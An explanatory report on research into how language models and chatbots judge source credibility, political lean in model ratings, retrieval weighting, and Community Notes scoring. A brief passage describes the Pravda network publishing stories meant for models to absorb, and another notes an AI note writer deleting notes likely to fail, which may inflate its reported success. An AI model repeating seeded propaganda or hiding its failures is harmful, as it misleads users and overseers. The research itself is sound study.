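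Ordinary readers may do no better than language models at rating news outlets. In a smaller experiment, Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers in Rome and a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 27 Italian outlets using the same procedure. Both chose criteria, looked at the homepage and read up to two articles. The Gemini system flagged every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but also many that NewsGuard considers reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

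### Testing the charge of political bias

Yang and Menczer looked for political bias using 2,683 sites. Other researchers had measured the partisanship of each site's audience by matching Twitter accounts with US voter registrations. A site shared only by Democrats scored −1, and one shared only by Republicans scored +1. The experts rated the left-leaning sites in this set higher on average, so higher ratings for those sites from a model would not by themselves show bias. Yang and Menczer therefore subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each site and compared the differences.

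By this measure, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning outlets by default. The lean was not statistically significant for GPT-4 or for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

Adding one sentence about political identity to the instructions could change the models' ratings. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets when told to identify as a Republican, and eight favoured left-leaning outlets when told to identify as a Democrat. When told to identify as an Independent, five showed no significant lean and four still leaned left. The Independent scores also matched the experts' ratings better than the default scores did. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore also change which outlets it treats as credible.

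The cause of the default lean is less clear. The model may favour one side, or the experts may. The outlets may also differ in quality, and the model may exaggerate or understate the difference. Subtracting the expert rating does not distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose experts give left-leaning sites 0.7 on average and right-leaning sites 0.5. A model with no political bias might spread its scores more widely than the experts do, so that 0.7 becomes 0.9 while 0.5 stays the same. It would then appear to favor left-leaning sites by 0.2. A model that bunched its scores together would appear to favor right-leaning sites.

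The size of the lean is also unclear. Yang and Menczer report the lean for all nine models as a t-statistic, which shows how confident one can be that two averages differ but not how large the difference is. With thousands of sites, even a small lean can be statistically significant.

Loru and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by counting wrong labels. They repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political orientation and NewsGuard label, so that no group dominated the result. Among sites that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than those of the centre or left. They think this probably happens because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so the models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. They do not conclude that the models have partisan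 preferences, but a wrong score harms a conservative publisher whatever its cause.

Even this comparison may not isolate political bias, because NewsGuard's "reliable" label covers everything from 60 to 100 points. If reliable right-leaning sites tend to score closer to 60 than left-leaning ones, a politically neutral but imprecise model would misjudge more of the right-leaning sites. Comparing left- and right-leaning sites with the same score would show whether this is happening.

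#### Could the lean come from the experts?

Wenzel Neves and colleagues examined the reference by adding a YouGov survey of how much Democrats, Independents and Republicans trust each American outlet. The table shows the rank correlations for the 27 American outlets.

| | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
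| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but so were the experts, and by a wider margin. Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that the models' apparent lean may therefore come from their agreement with experts. A rough calculation supports this. The experts correlated with Democrats at 0.72, so a model that correlated with the experts at 0.8, and had nothing else in common with Democrats, would correlate with Democrats at about 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58, which is higher than any of the three models did.

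The German results were less consistent. All three models' ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than to those of any political camp, and Llama's were slightly closer to those of the "liberal right" than to those of either left-wing camp.

This explanation can't account for Yang and Menczer's result, which measures how far the models' ratings depart from the experts'. The result also doesn't show whether the experts are biased. They might favour outlets that Democrats like, or Republicans might distrust some accurate outlets. An experiment by Pennycook and Rand, which Yang and Menczer cite, provides some evidence in the experts' favour. Participants' ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with those of experts.

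A more basic problem with the Bangladesh audit is that its comparison between parties depends on labels that the models themselves assigned. Prama and Islam report that six of the nine models favoured the Awami League over the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, the country's other major party. But their respondents labelled 19 of the 20 outlets independent, one aligned with the Awami League and none aligned with its rival. For most of the models, the labels differed from the respondents' on at least half the outlets. The result may show that models give higher scores to outlets they label as aligned with the Awami League, but not that they favour outlets that support it.

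#### Designs that separate the causes

One type of experiment changes only the name of the outlet attached to a story. Khan and colleagues tried this on stories they wrote themselves and on real ones from AllSides, which presents left, centre and right versions of the same event. In the AllSides test, the models saw the stories' headlines, text and outlets, then chose among them. Switching the outlet names noticeably changed which stories the models selected. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets regardless of the story's content, which added to an existing tendency to pass over stories from the right.

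*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) applied the same idea to models that read images. Liao and Cao made screenshots of six neutral articles, changed the outlet's name at the top, and measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the source was credible. For one Alibaba model, the average result corresponded to odds of roughly 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" for the New York Times and about 100 to 1 against "yes" for the National Enquirer.

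The model ranked the eight outlets in much the same order as Media Bias/Fact Check, with a correlation of 0.88, but with so few outlets the margin of error ran from 0.26 to 1.00. In one clear mistake, which went against the supposed liberal lean, the model ranked the conservative Daily Mail above the left-leaning Daily Mirror, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the Mirror higher.

Swapping only the outlet's name shows that the model responds to the outlet's identity. That response may be justified, because an outlet's record is a legitimate reason to trust or doubt it. Liao and Cao consider most of the effect warranted.

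In another design, Eldifrawi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 assess articles for accuracy, political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines without telling it which site had published them. They then predicted each site's rating from these assessments, giving more weight to recent articles. The method graded factual reporting correctly for 95% of sites, ten percentage points more than the method that relied on the model's prior knowledge. When tested on 60 of the sites, Llama could not identify the publisher from the text, so the outlet's reputation could hardly have influenced its assessment.

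Hiding an outlet's name does not remove bias from the reference ratings. Eldifrawi and colleagues trained the final step to reproduce Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so it would also learn any political slant in them. To find out whether left- and right-leaning outlets differ in accuracy, researchers would need to sample articles from both, remove the outlets' names and have fact-checkers of mixed political views verify the claims. None of these studies did that on a large scale, so their results don't show how much of the measured lean is error.

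### Tests on newer models

Research on 2026 models has so far focused on other questions. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) evaluates how well four leading models answer questions about the news, including the quality of the sources they cite. Panels of senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards. The panels deliberately include people with different outlooks, which addresses one weakness of relying on a single rating organization.

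NewsBench would not show whether a model prefers one newspaper to another. Its source score depends only on the type of source, such as scholarly or journalistic, and whether a state controls it, so a careful newspaper and a careless one can receive the same score. Deciding whether a state controls a source also requires judgment. The guidelines list Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as editorially independent. The experts' agreement on this question was 0.93 while they were developing the guidelines but 0.69 in the final test, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

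*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) compares how often four recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly reject genuine entertainment stories and genuine hard news. Each model labels individual articles real or fake and gives each one a credibility score from 0 to 1. The same method could show whether models reject certain kinds of reliable outlet more often than others.

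It remains uncertain whether stronger models rate outlets better. Yang and Menczer found that larger models in the same family were not consistently more accurate or less biased, and that the older GPT-3.5 matched expert ratings as well as their nine models did on average. But Liao and Cao found that larger models' rankings of eight outlets were closer to people's rankings. Web search makes the question harder to test, because a chatbot may find the expert ratings that researchers want to compare it with. Its agreement with the experts would then show only that it can copy their ratings.

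## How chatbots weigh sources when they answer

When someone asks a chatbot when the polls close or whether two medicines interact, it chooses which pages to answer from without giving any of them a score. This implicit weighting affects users more than the ratings a model gives on request, because most users never ask a chatbot to rate a newspaper.

### From question to answer

A chatbot with web access usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents related to the question and the model writes an answer from them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The model turns the user's request into a search query and receives up to ten results, each with a title, some text and a web address. It compares the results with the request, then selects from them or searches again.

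The wording of the query already favours some pages. A search for a candidate's name plus "scandal" brings up different pages from one for the name plus "voting record", and a page that no query brings up has no weight.

Ranking comes next. In simple systems, a program converts the question q and each document d into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and ranks the documents by the angle between the vectors:

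sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A value near 1 means that the question and the document are about much the same thing. The formula does not include who wrote the document, so a clinical guideline and an AI-written health post on the same topic can get similar scores, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Large search engines also use signs of reputation, such as links from other sites, but the chatbot's user does not see how much these counted.

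The model then reads the top results. If they disagree, it must choose one claim, blend them or report the dispute. It merges the claims it keeps into one text and adds citations, which show where a claim appears but not how much each page influenced the answer. Most experiments focus on the reading and merging steps, because there researchers can hold the pages fixed and change one feature at a time.

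### Which source wins a disagreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 freely downloadable models choose between two conflicting sources. They used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. One table might be attributed to an invented civil registry and the other to an invented social media user. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each fact without the source names, and how far adding the names shifted that probability. They showed every pair in both orders.

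All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". They ranked government bodies highest overall, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Within each type of source, the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

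A cautious reader might rank sources in much the same way, but the experiment cannot show whether the ranking is right, because both facts in each pair were invented and equally plausible. The right ranking may also depend on the claim, since a civil registry is a good authority on a date of birth, but a government may be a poor one on whether it has jailed a journalist.

Schuster and colleagues also let the models say that the question could not be answered, which was the correct response when the two tables were equally plausible. Most models still chose one table over the other in the majority of cases.

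When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers did not always match the models' behaviour. In 139 of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the stated preference had the same direction as the actual one but was stronger, and in 38 it had the opposite direction. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour, so a survey that asked models for their preferences would make them look more alike than they are.

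An author's nationality can also affect how chatbots judge a statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models judge the same statements with and without information about the author. The models largely agreed with each other without that information. When the author was described as Chinese, all four agreed less with the statements, and the effect was strongest in the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. This resembles Fricker's testimonial injustice more closely than a preference for registries does, because only the description of the speaker changed.

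### Recognizing the better source without using it

A source's track record is better evidence than its type. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which observers disagree about, for example, a schedule or an object's location. In one test, they gave the model each of two observers' past accuracy. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how far the model's choices shifted. In a separate session, they asked the model which observer had the better record.

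The table shows six of the 13 models. Its last column shows how much each model's choices shifted depending on whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

| Model | Identified the observer with the better record | Shift when the records were exchanged | Shift due to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
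| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

All six models could tell which observer had been right more often. This made no difference to the Qwen model's choice, while GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Following the better record is sensible when everything else is equal. Independence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices, which looks like a weakness, although the model follows track record so completely that any effect of independence may be hard to detect.

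Some models also responded to features unrelated to the truth. Changing the order of the text shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, an older Qwen model, by 44 points. An ordinary accuracy test would miss most of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, every model in the table was right at least 96% of the time.

Instructions could change how models weighed sources. For two of the Qwen models, the researchers laid out the evidence as a structured list and then added an explicit principle for weighing it. The principle raised the models' response to track records by 39 and 47 points. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable gain.

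### When fabricated statistics earn trust

Track records were written into those scenarios, so the models had only to use them. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, set a harder task, in which the model had to notice for itself that a source's numbers were impossible. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for instance of the share of customers a company keeps. In the most revealing version, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers changed how that source presented its figure and measured its influence:

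influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources)

A result of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it adopted the dissenter's figure.

In one thread, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, while the others put it at about 82%. For the analyst's study of 2,400 customers, the interval should run from roughly 47% to 51%, which is more than 60 times as wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning called the interval suspicious, but the model still estimated retention at 52 to 55%, giving the analyst an influence of between 0.8 and 0.9.

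Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of a method increased the dissenter's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Yet when the models reviewed the retention claim on its own, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time.

That contrast is slightly weaker than it looks. The review instructions led the models to criticize every valid claim as well, so they were already searching for faults. The 74% also combines three subjects, and in the marketing scenario the models rarely identified the flaw even in isolation, so part of the influence there came from the models not understanding the statistics.

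To look for an explanation, Pradhan and Goley trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on two of the models. When a claim stood alone, the probes could usually separate valid statistics from impossible ones, even in a subject they had not been trained on. In the four-source thread, they did little better than chance. A different probe, which separated sound methods from inappropriate jargon, still worked. The models' internal activity in the thread seems to reflect whether a message has the form of competent analysis, but no longer reliably reflects whether its numbers are possible.

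The researchers conclude that telling models to verify statistics makes them discount all statistics instead of helping them tell good ones from bad. Results for some models were more encouraging. When a checklist named the exact tests to apply, the dissenter's influence on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. However, users would seldom know which tests to name, and the checklist made two other models give more weight to both kinds of statistics.

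### Choosing a worse result from a favoured site

Song and colleagues studied choices that involve no disputed facts. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and let the models run their own searches. They compared results that met the same requirements, to separate a preference for a site from a preference for its offers. They also rotated each list until every result had appeared in every position.

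Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and these were largely the same sites across models. For example, ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

The researchers then compared pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases in which the model chose only one. The typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. It chose the worse result 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

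Some of this preference could serve the user, because a hotel site may have merits that its search result does not mention, such as fair refunds. But when Song and colleagues changed only the site a result seemed to come from, keeping its title and text, a favoured label made the result more likely to be selected in every model and domain. Adding information that was missing from a result weakened the preference. This suggests that models, like people, use a site's reputation to fill in missing information, and that little-known sellers with sparse listings lose the most.

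### Counting copies as witnesses

Four pages that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they do not all repeat the same original. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely at the start. One source that is right 80% of the time supports A, and four pages that are each right 60% of the time support B.

The strength of each report is its likelihood ratio, the chance that the source would give this report if it were true divided by the chance that it would give it if it were false. For the strong source this is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and for each weak page it is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If all the sources are independent, the ratios multiply:

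odds of B = (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) / 4 = 5.06 / 4 ≈ 1.27

Odds of 1.27 to 1 are a probability of about 56%, so B wins narrowly. If the four weak pages are copies of one page, they count only once:

odds of B = 1.5 / 4 = 0.375

The probability of B is then about 27%. Ten copies of the same page don't change that, but a reader who mistook them for ten independent pages would put it at 94%. Software can produce copies at almost no cost, so anyone who can make them look independent can use them to outweigh a much better source.

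Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse language models' preference for the more credible one. They designed further training that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether reports were independent. But the scenarios included each report's origin. Publishers rarely disclose that a web page is a rewrite of another, so a model that correctly discounts copies may still fail to recognize them.

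### The Ballot Brief and the 2026 midterms

On October 30, 2026, the Washington Post reported that The Ballot Brief, an obscure one-person website, had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections. The Post found errors on the site that had also appeared in those answers. According to the journalist Gina Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, the owner had no malicious intent, and the site happened to suit language models, partly because it supplied citations. Chua thinks the models were "looking for structure rather than reliability". Her explanation fits the finding that the look of careful analysis earns trust, though nobody has tested it by changing the site's format and checking whether chatbots' citations of the site change.

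ChatGPT cited the site far less after the Post raised the matter, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it less after the story appeared. Anthropic's chatbot cited it more. The timing suggests that some companies intervened, although Chua does not report what they did. The correction began with a newspaper's questions, and voters had no credibility score that might have warned them about the site.

Chatbots also differed in how they treated sites with a clearer motive. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR on websites of unknown origin that posed as local news outlets in key House races. The sites appeared in ChatGPT's answers, but Google's products did not promote them.

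Voters would have found it hard to check the sources themselves. A study for the group Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers about 63 races from seven chatbots and AI search products, along with 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the products differed substantially in accuracy.

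Many voting questions have a clearly authoritative source, the state's own election website. But the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative information in under half of cases.

The way a voter asks a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), a study of six models by a research group that tracks disinformation, found that the models mostly cited government sources when asked neutral questions. They cited news media more often when a question contained a false or misleading claim, perhaps because journalists publish most fact-checks. Only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns.

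### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, deliberately seeks the kind of influence that the Ballot Brief seems to have gained by accident. Chua says the network has published millions of stories designed for language models to absorb and repeat. These stories can reach a chatbot's answer if a developer includes them in the model's training text or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web.

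It is unclear how well chatbots weigh sources. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* quotes an older NewsGuard finding that ten leading models repeated Russian disinformation about a third of the time and cited fake news sites seeded from Moscow as authoritative. In ISD's newer test, no model affirmed a false or misleading claim in more than 4% of its answers to English questions. The two results are hard to compare because ISD asked about American elections, which thousands of journalists cover, while NewsGuard asked about claims from Russian propaganda.

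The difference in coverage may explain much of the gap. The Next Web points to "data voids", topics on which few original reports exist. When a propaganda page covers such a topic, the search finds no better source to contradict it. In the earlier example, a single weak page that nothing contradicts would make B 60% likely, and ten copies mistaken for independent pages would raise that to 98%.

Neither test measures how often real users see the propaganda, which depends on how many of them ask about such topics. If data voids are the main cause, publishing accurate reports on neglected topics might help more than removing propaganda from training text.

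### Giving sources an explicit reliability weight

One proposed remedy is to put trust into the ranking formula. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability prior, a fixed number for its type of source:

score = sim(q, d) × prior

The priors for health information were chosen by judgment. The right-hand column of the table shows how similar to the question each type of document must be to tie with a highly relevant document (similarity 0.90) from an unknown source.

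| Type of source | Prior | Similarity needed to tie |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Organization's report | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | Cannot tie |

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried this on 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, the program took the 15 most similar documents, reordered them by the new score and kept the top five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 48% to 72%.

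The method was much less effective against deliberate falsehood. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading medical claims. Across ten questions, they filled 16 of the 50 top-five places under the old ranking and 14 under the new one, and for two questions they did better than before. The test was also easy, because these documents were labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. The researchers acknowledge that someone who gave a false document a reputable label would avoid the penalty.

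Chua objects that lists of trusted sites favour outlets with a long history and a known brand, which entrenches them against newcomers. The table shows that an established newspaper's article could be less than half as relevant to the question as a new local site's report and still outrank it, provided both were among the 15 documents. The new site would then get fewer readers and citations with which to build a reputation. Chua also asks who would decide the weights, and would prefer software that follows a scripted check of each site.

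The priors may also count reputation twice. When a program moves government pages and established newspapers up the list, it promotes sources that the model, judging by the results of Schuster and colleagues, already favours. A designer who sets the prior for established news at 0.75 therefore does not know how much weight such sources will have in the final answer.

Still, a written prior is easier to challenge than implicit weighting, because a publisher can argue that its site belongs in another category. Putting official websites first would also do little harm to new sources on questions such as where to vote. Fixed priors are harder to justify for breaking news and reporting on governments, where the best source may be a person or a small outlet that no list yet includes.

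## Trust scores for accounts on social platforms

Social platforms have too many accounts for analysts to rate one by one, so they score accounts on behaviour, such as which posts a user reports and how they rate other people's work. Most of these scores are secret. The main exception is Community Notes, the program on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. X publishes the program's code and data.

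### Facebook's score for people who report false news

In August 2018 the Washington Post reported that Facebook had begun giving its users a trustworthiness score between 0 and 1. Facebook had long relied on users to report false stories, but some were reporting accurate ones, according to *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, the South China Morning Post's partial reprint of the article. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, said people did this because they disagreed with a story or wanted to target its publisher. If every report counted equally, an organized group could make an accurate article look suspect.

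Lyons gave the Post one example of what raised or lowered the score. If a user reported an article as false and a fact-checker confirmed this, Facebook might give that user's next report more weight than one from somebody who reported true and false articles indiscriminately. Morris (2018) noted in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* that Lyons did not go into detail about the criteria, which worried some privacy experts.

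Facebook denied that it gave anyone a single reputation score, and Lyons described the number as one measurement among thousands of behavioural clues. The distinction is reasonable, since a person who is bad at spotting false news may be honest in everything else. But users could not see their scores, and nobody outside the company could tell where else it used them. In *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it's top secret* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018), Mathew Ingram asked whether a low score would also reduce the reach of a user's own posts.

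Another problem with the method in Lyons's example is that fact-checkers review only a small share of articles, so a user who correctly reports obscure falsehoods may never get credit.

It is unclear whether Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses the score. Meta has ended its fact-checking program in the United States, which supplied the confirmations that Lyons described. Meta's *Community Notes*, which describes how the company now judges contributors, does not mention the 2018 score.

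Today, X gives a similar score to users who request notes on posts. This "requester helpfulness score" is based on the outcomes of their earlier requests, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

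Twitter started Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if an algorithm gives it the status "Helpful".

At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating with this formula:

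predicted rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful, h is the individual rater's leniency, i is the note's helpfulness, f is the rater's viewpoint, and g is the note's viewpoint. The product of f and g raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The algorithm treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics and infers viewpoints only from who agrees with whom. It also penalizes large values, and in the original version the penalty on i was five times the penalty on f and g. The algorithm therefore attributes a good rating to the note's own helpfulness only when a shared viewpoint does not explain it.

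X publishes a note only if its value of i reaches 0.40. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold and puts the cut-off for "Not Helpful" at −0.05, compared with −0.08 in the 2022 version. Notes between these two values keep the status "Needs More Ratings". X has since added other checks, but this formula remains the core of the system.

In this invented example, μ is 0.4, every rater has average leniency (h = 0), and each rater belongs to side A (f = 1) or side B (f = −1). The example leaves out the penalties for simplicity.

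| | Side A: rated helpful | Side B: rated helpful | Overall | g | i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.10 | Not shown |
| Note 2 | 41 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 0 | 0.42 | Shown |

For Note 1, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for side A and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for side B, which matches the ratings exactly. Viewpoint explains nearly all of Note 1's support, so i stays low, and it would stay low even with another thousand supporters from side A. Note 2 has a lower approval rate but passes because both sides like it. Under the old 84% rule, Note 1 would have passed and Note 2 would have failed.

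This rule measures agreement between viewpoints, not accuracy, so an accurate correction fails if one side refuses to accept it, and a mistake that both sides share can pass. Still, in a survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues, those who saw a chosen note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

### How raters gain and lose influence

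Community Notes also scores its raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024, describes two rounds of scoring. The first uses ratings from everyone who has made at least ten and gives each note a provisional status. The second leaves out raters with poor records. A rater's score is:

rater helpfulness = (s − 10 × h) / t

In this formula, t is the number of the rater's valid ratings, and s is how many of them matched the note's final status. The letter h is now the number of notes the rater called helpful but other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so raters can't improve their scores by copying known results.

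A rater needs a score of at least 0.66 for their ratings to count in the second round. Someone with 15 matches out of 20 scores 0.75 and qualifies. If they had also rated one abusive note helpful, they would score (15 − 10) / 20 = 0.25, and the second round would ignore all their ratings. Raters who write notes must meet further conditions, including having at least five Helpful notes for each Not Helpful one. In the 2022 version, these filters removed about half of all raters.

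A separate score, Rating Impact, determines who may write notes. Twitter explained in 2022 that new contributors started at zero and could write notes once they reached five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not.

Both scores resemble outcome-checked scores, but X compares each rating with a later verdict by other raters. Someone who recognizes a false note that most others like will therefore lose standing.

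To look for signs that this rule changes how people rate, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after October 1, 2022, shortly after Twitter introduced Rating Impact. The share of raters with the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also turned away from notes on controversial subjects, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

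The researchers explain this with a model in which a contributor compromises between a private opinion r and the result they expect, m:

reported rating = ρ × r + (1 − ρ) × m

Suppose a contributor privately rates a note 0.9 but expects the consensus to be 0.2. If they give their own opinion a weight, ρ, of 0.6 and the expected consensus the remaining 0.4, they will report a rating of 0.62. The researchers assume that ρ is lower on controversial notes, where independent opinions are most useful.

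The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Twitter loosened its definition of "Helpful" at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. Lower dependence on viewpoint could even be good, if raters were judging notes more fairly.

As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the algorithm accounts for their viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. In tests on past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6%. But a predictable rater can still be wrong, and a program that always votes the same way would be very predictable.

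### Notes that arrive late or never

Most Community Notes never appear in public. Fortune (2025) reported a study that put the share above 90%. Similarly, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a paper from the think tank R Street Institute that covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, reports that only 8.9% of the notes people wrote reached Helpful status, and 5.7% of those about politics.

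Some notes on X stay undecided because too few people rate them. A note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. The other 46% had enough ratings but no agreement, so more raters would not necessarily help. X also holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side.

Notes that succeed take hours. In R Street's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.3 hours for notes written by people. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours. Some of the delay is deliberate. Under a March 2025 revision of the Community Notes documentation, X waits at least 30 minutes before showing any note, and up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts the note will lose its Helpful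 status.

Notes that gain Helpful status early can also attract organized opposition. In June 2025, CJR reported that the operator of a Telegram channel had asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on the channel's false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had gained Helpful status after about three hours but lost it about a day later. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, though CJR found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

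There is much less evidence on whether the notes are accurate than on whether raters like them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Medical claims are easier to check against published research than many political claims, so the figure may not apply to other subjects.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025 X has let developers run AI accounts that write notes, while people still do the rating. X gives these accounts a score of their own, called the hit rate:

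hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

An AI writer with 15 notes rated Helpful, 5 rated Not Helpful and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and can submit up to 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, the limit rises to 500. The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so notes that few people saw do not lower the writer's hit rate.

R Street's study and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reach different conclusions about how AI notes compare with human ones. R Street compared all AI accounts with all human writers, while Li and Bakker tested only their own AI writer.

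| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached Helpful status (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Reached Helpful status (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share of verdicts that were favourable (R Street) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Rated Not Helpful (Li and Bakker) | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median time to a verdict (R Street) | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Median time to Helpful status (Li and Bakker) | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

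Li and Bakker point out that their AI submitted notes later than people did, so its notes received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalizes. In both studies, raters seldom judged AI notes unhelpful.

However, R Street's 88.8% figure may be too high. SpaceXAI's AI account, the Community Writer, checks the ratings on its notes every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. A deleted note may never receive a Not Helpful verdict, in which case R Street's calculation leaves it out. Miller and colleagues count such deletions as failures in their comparison.

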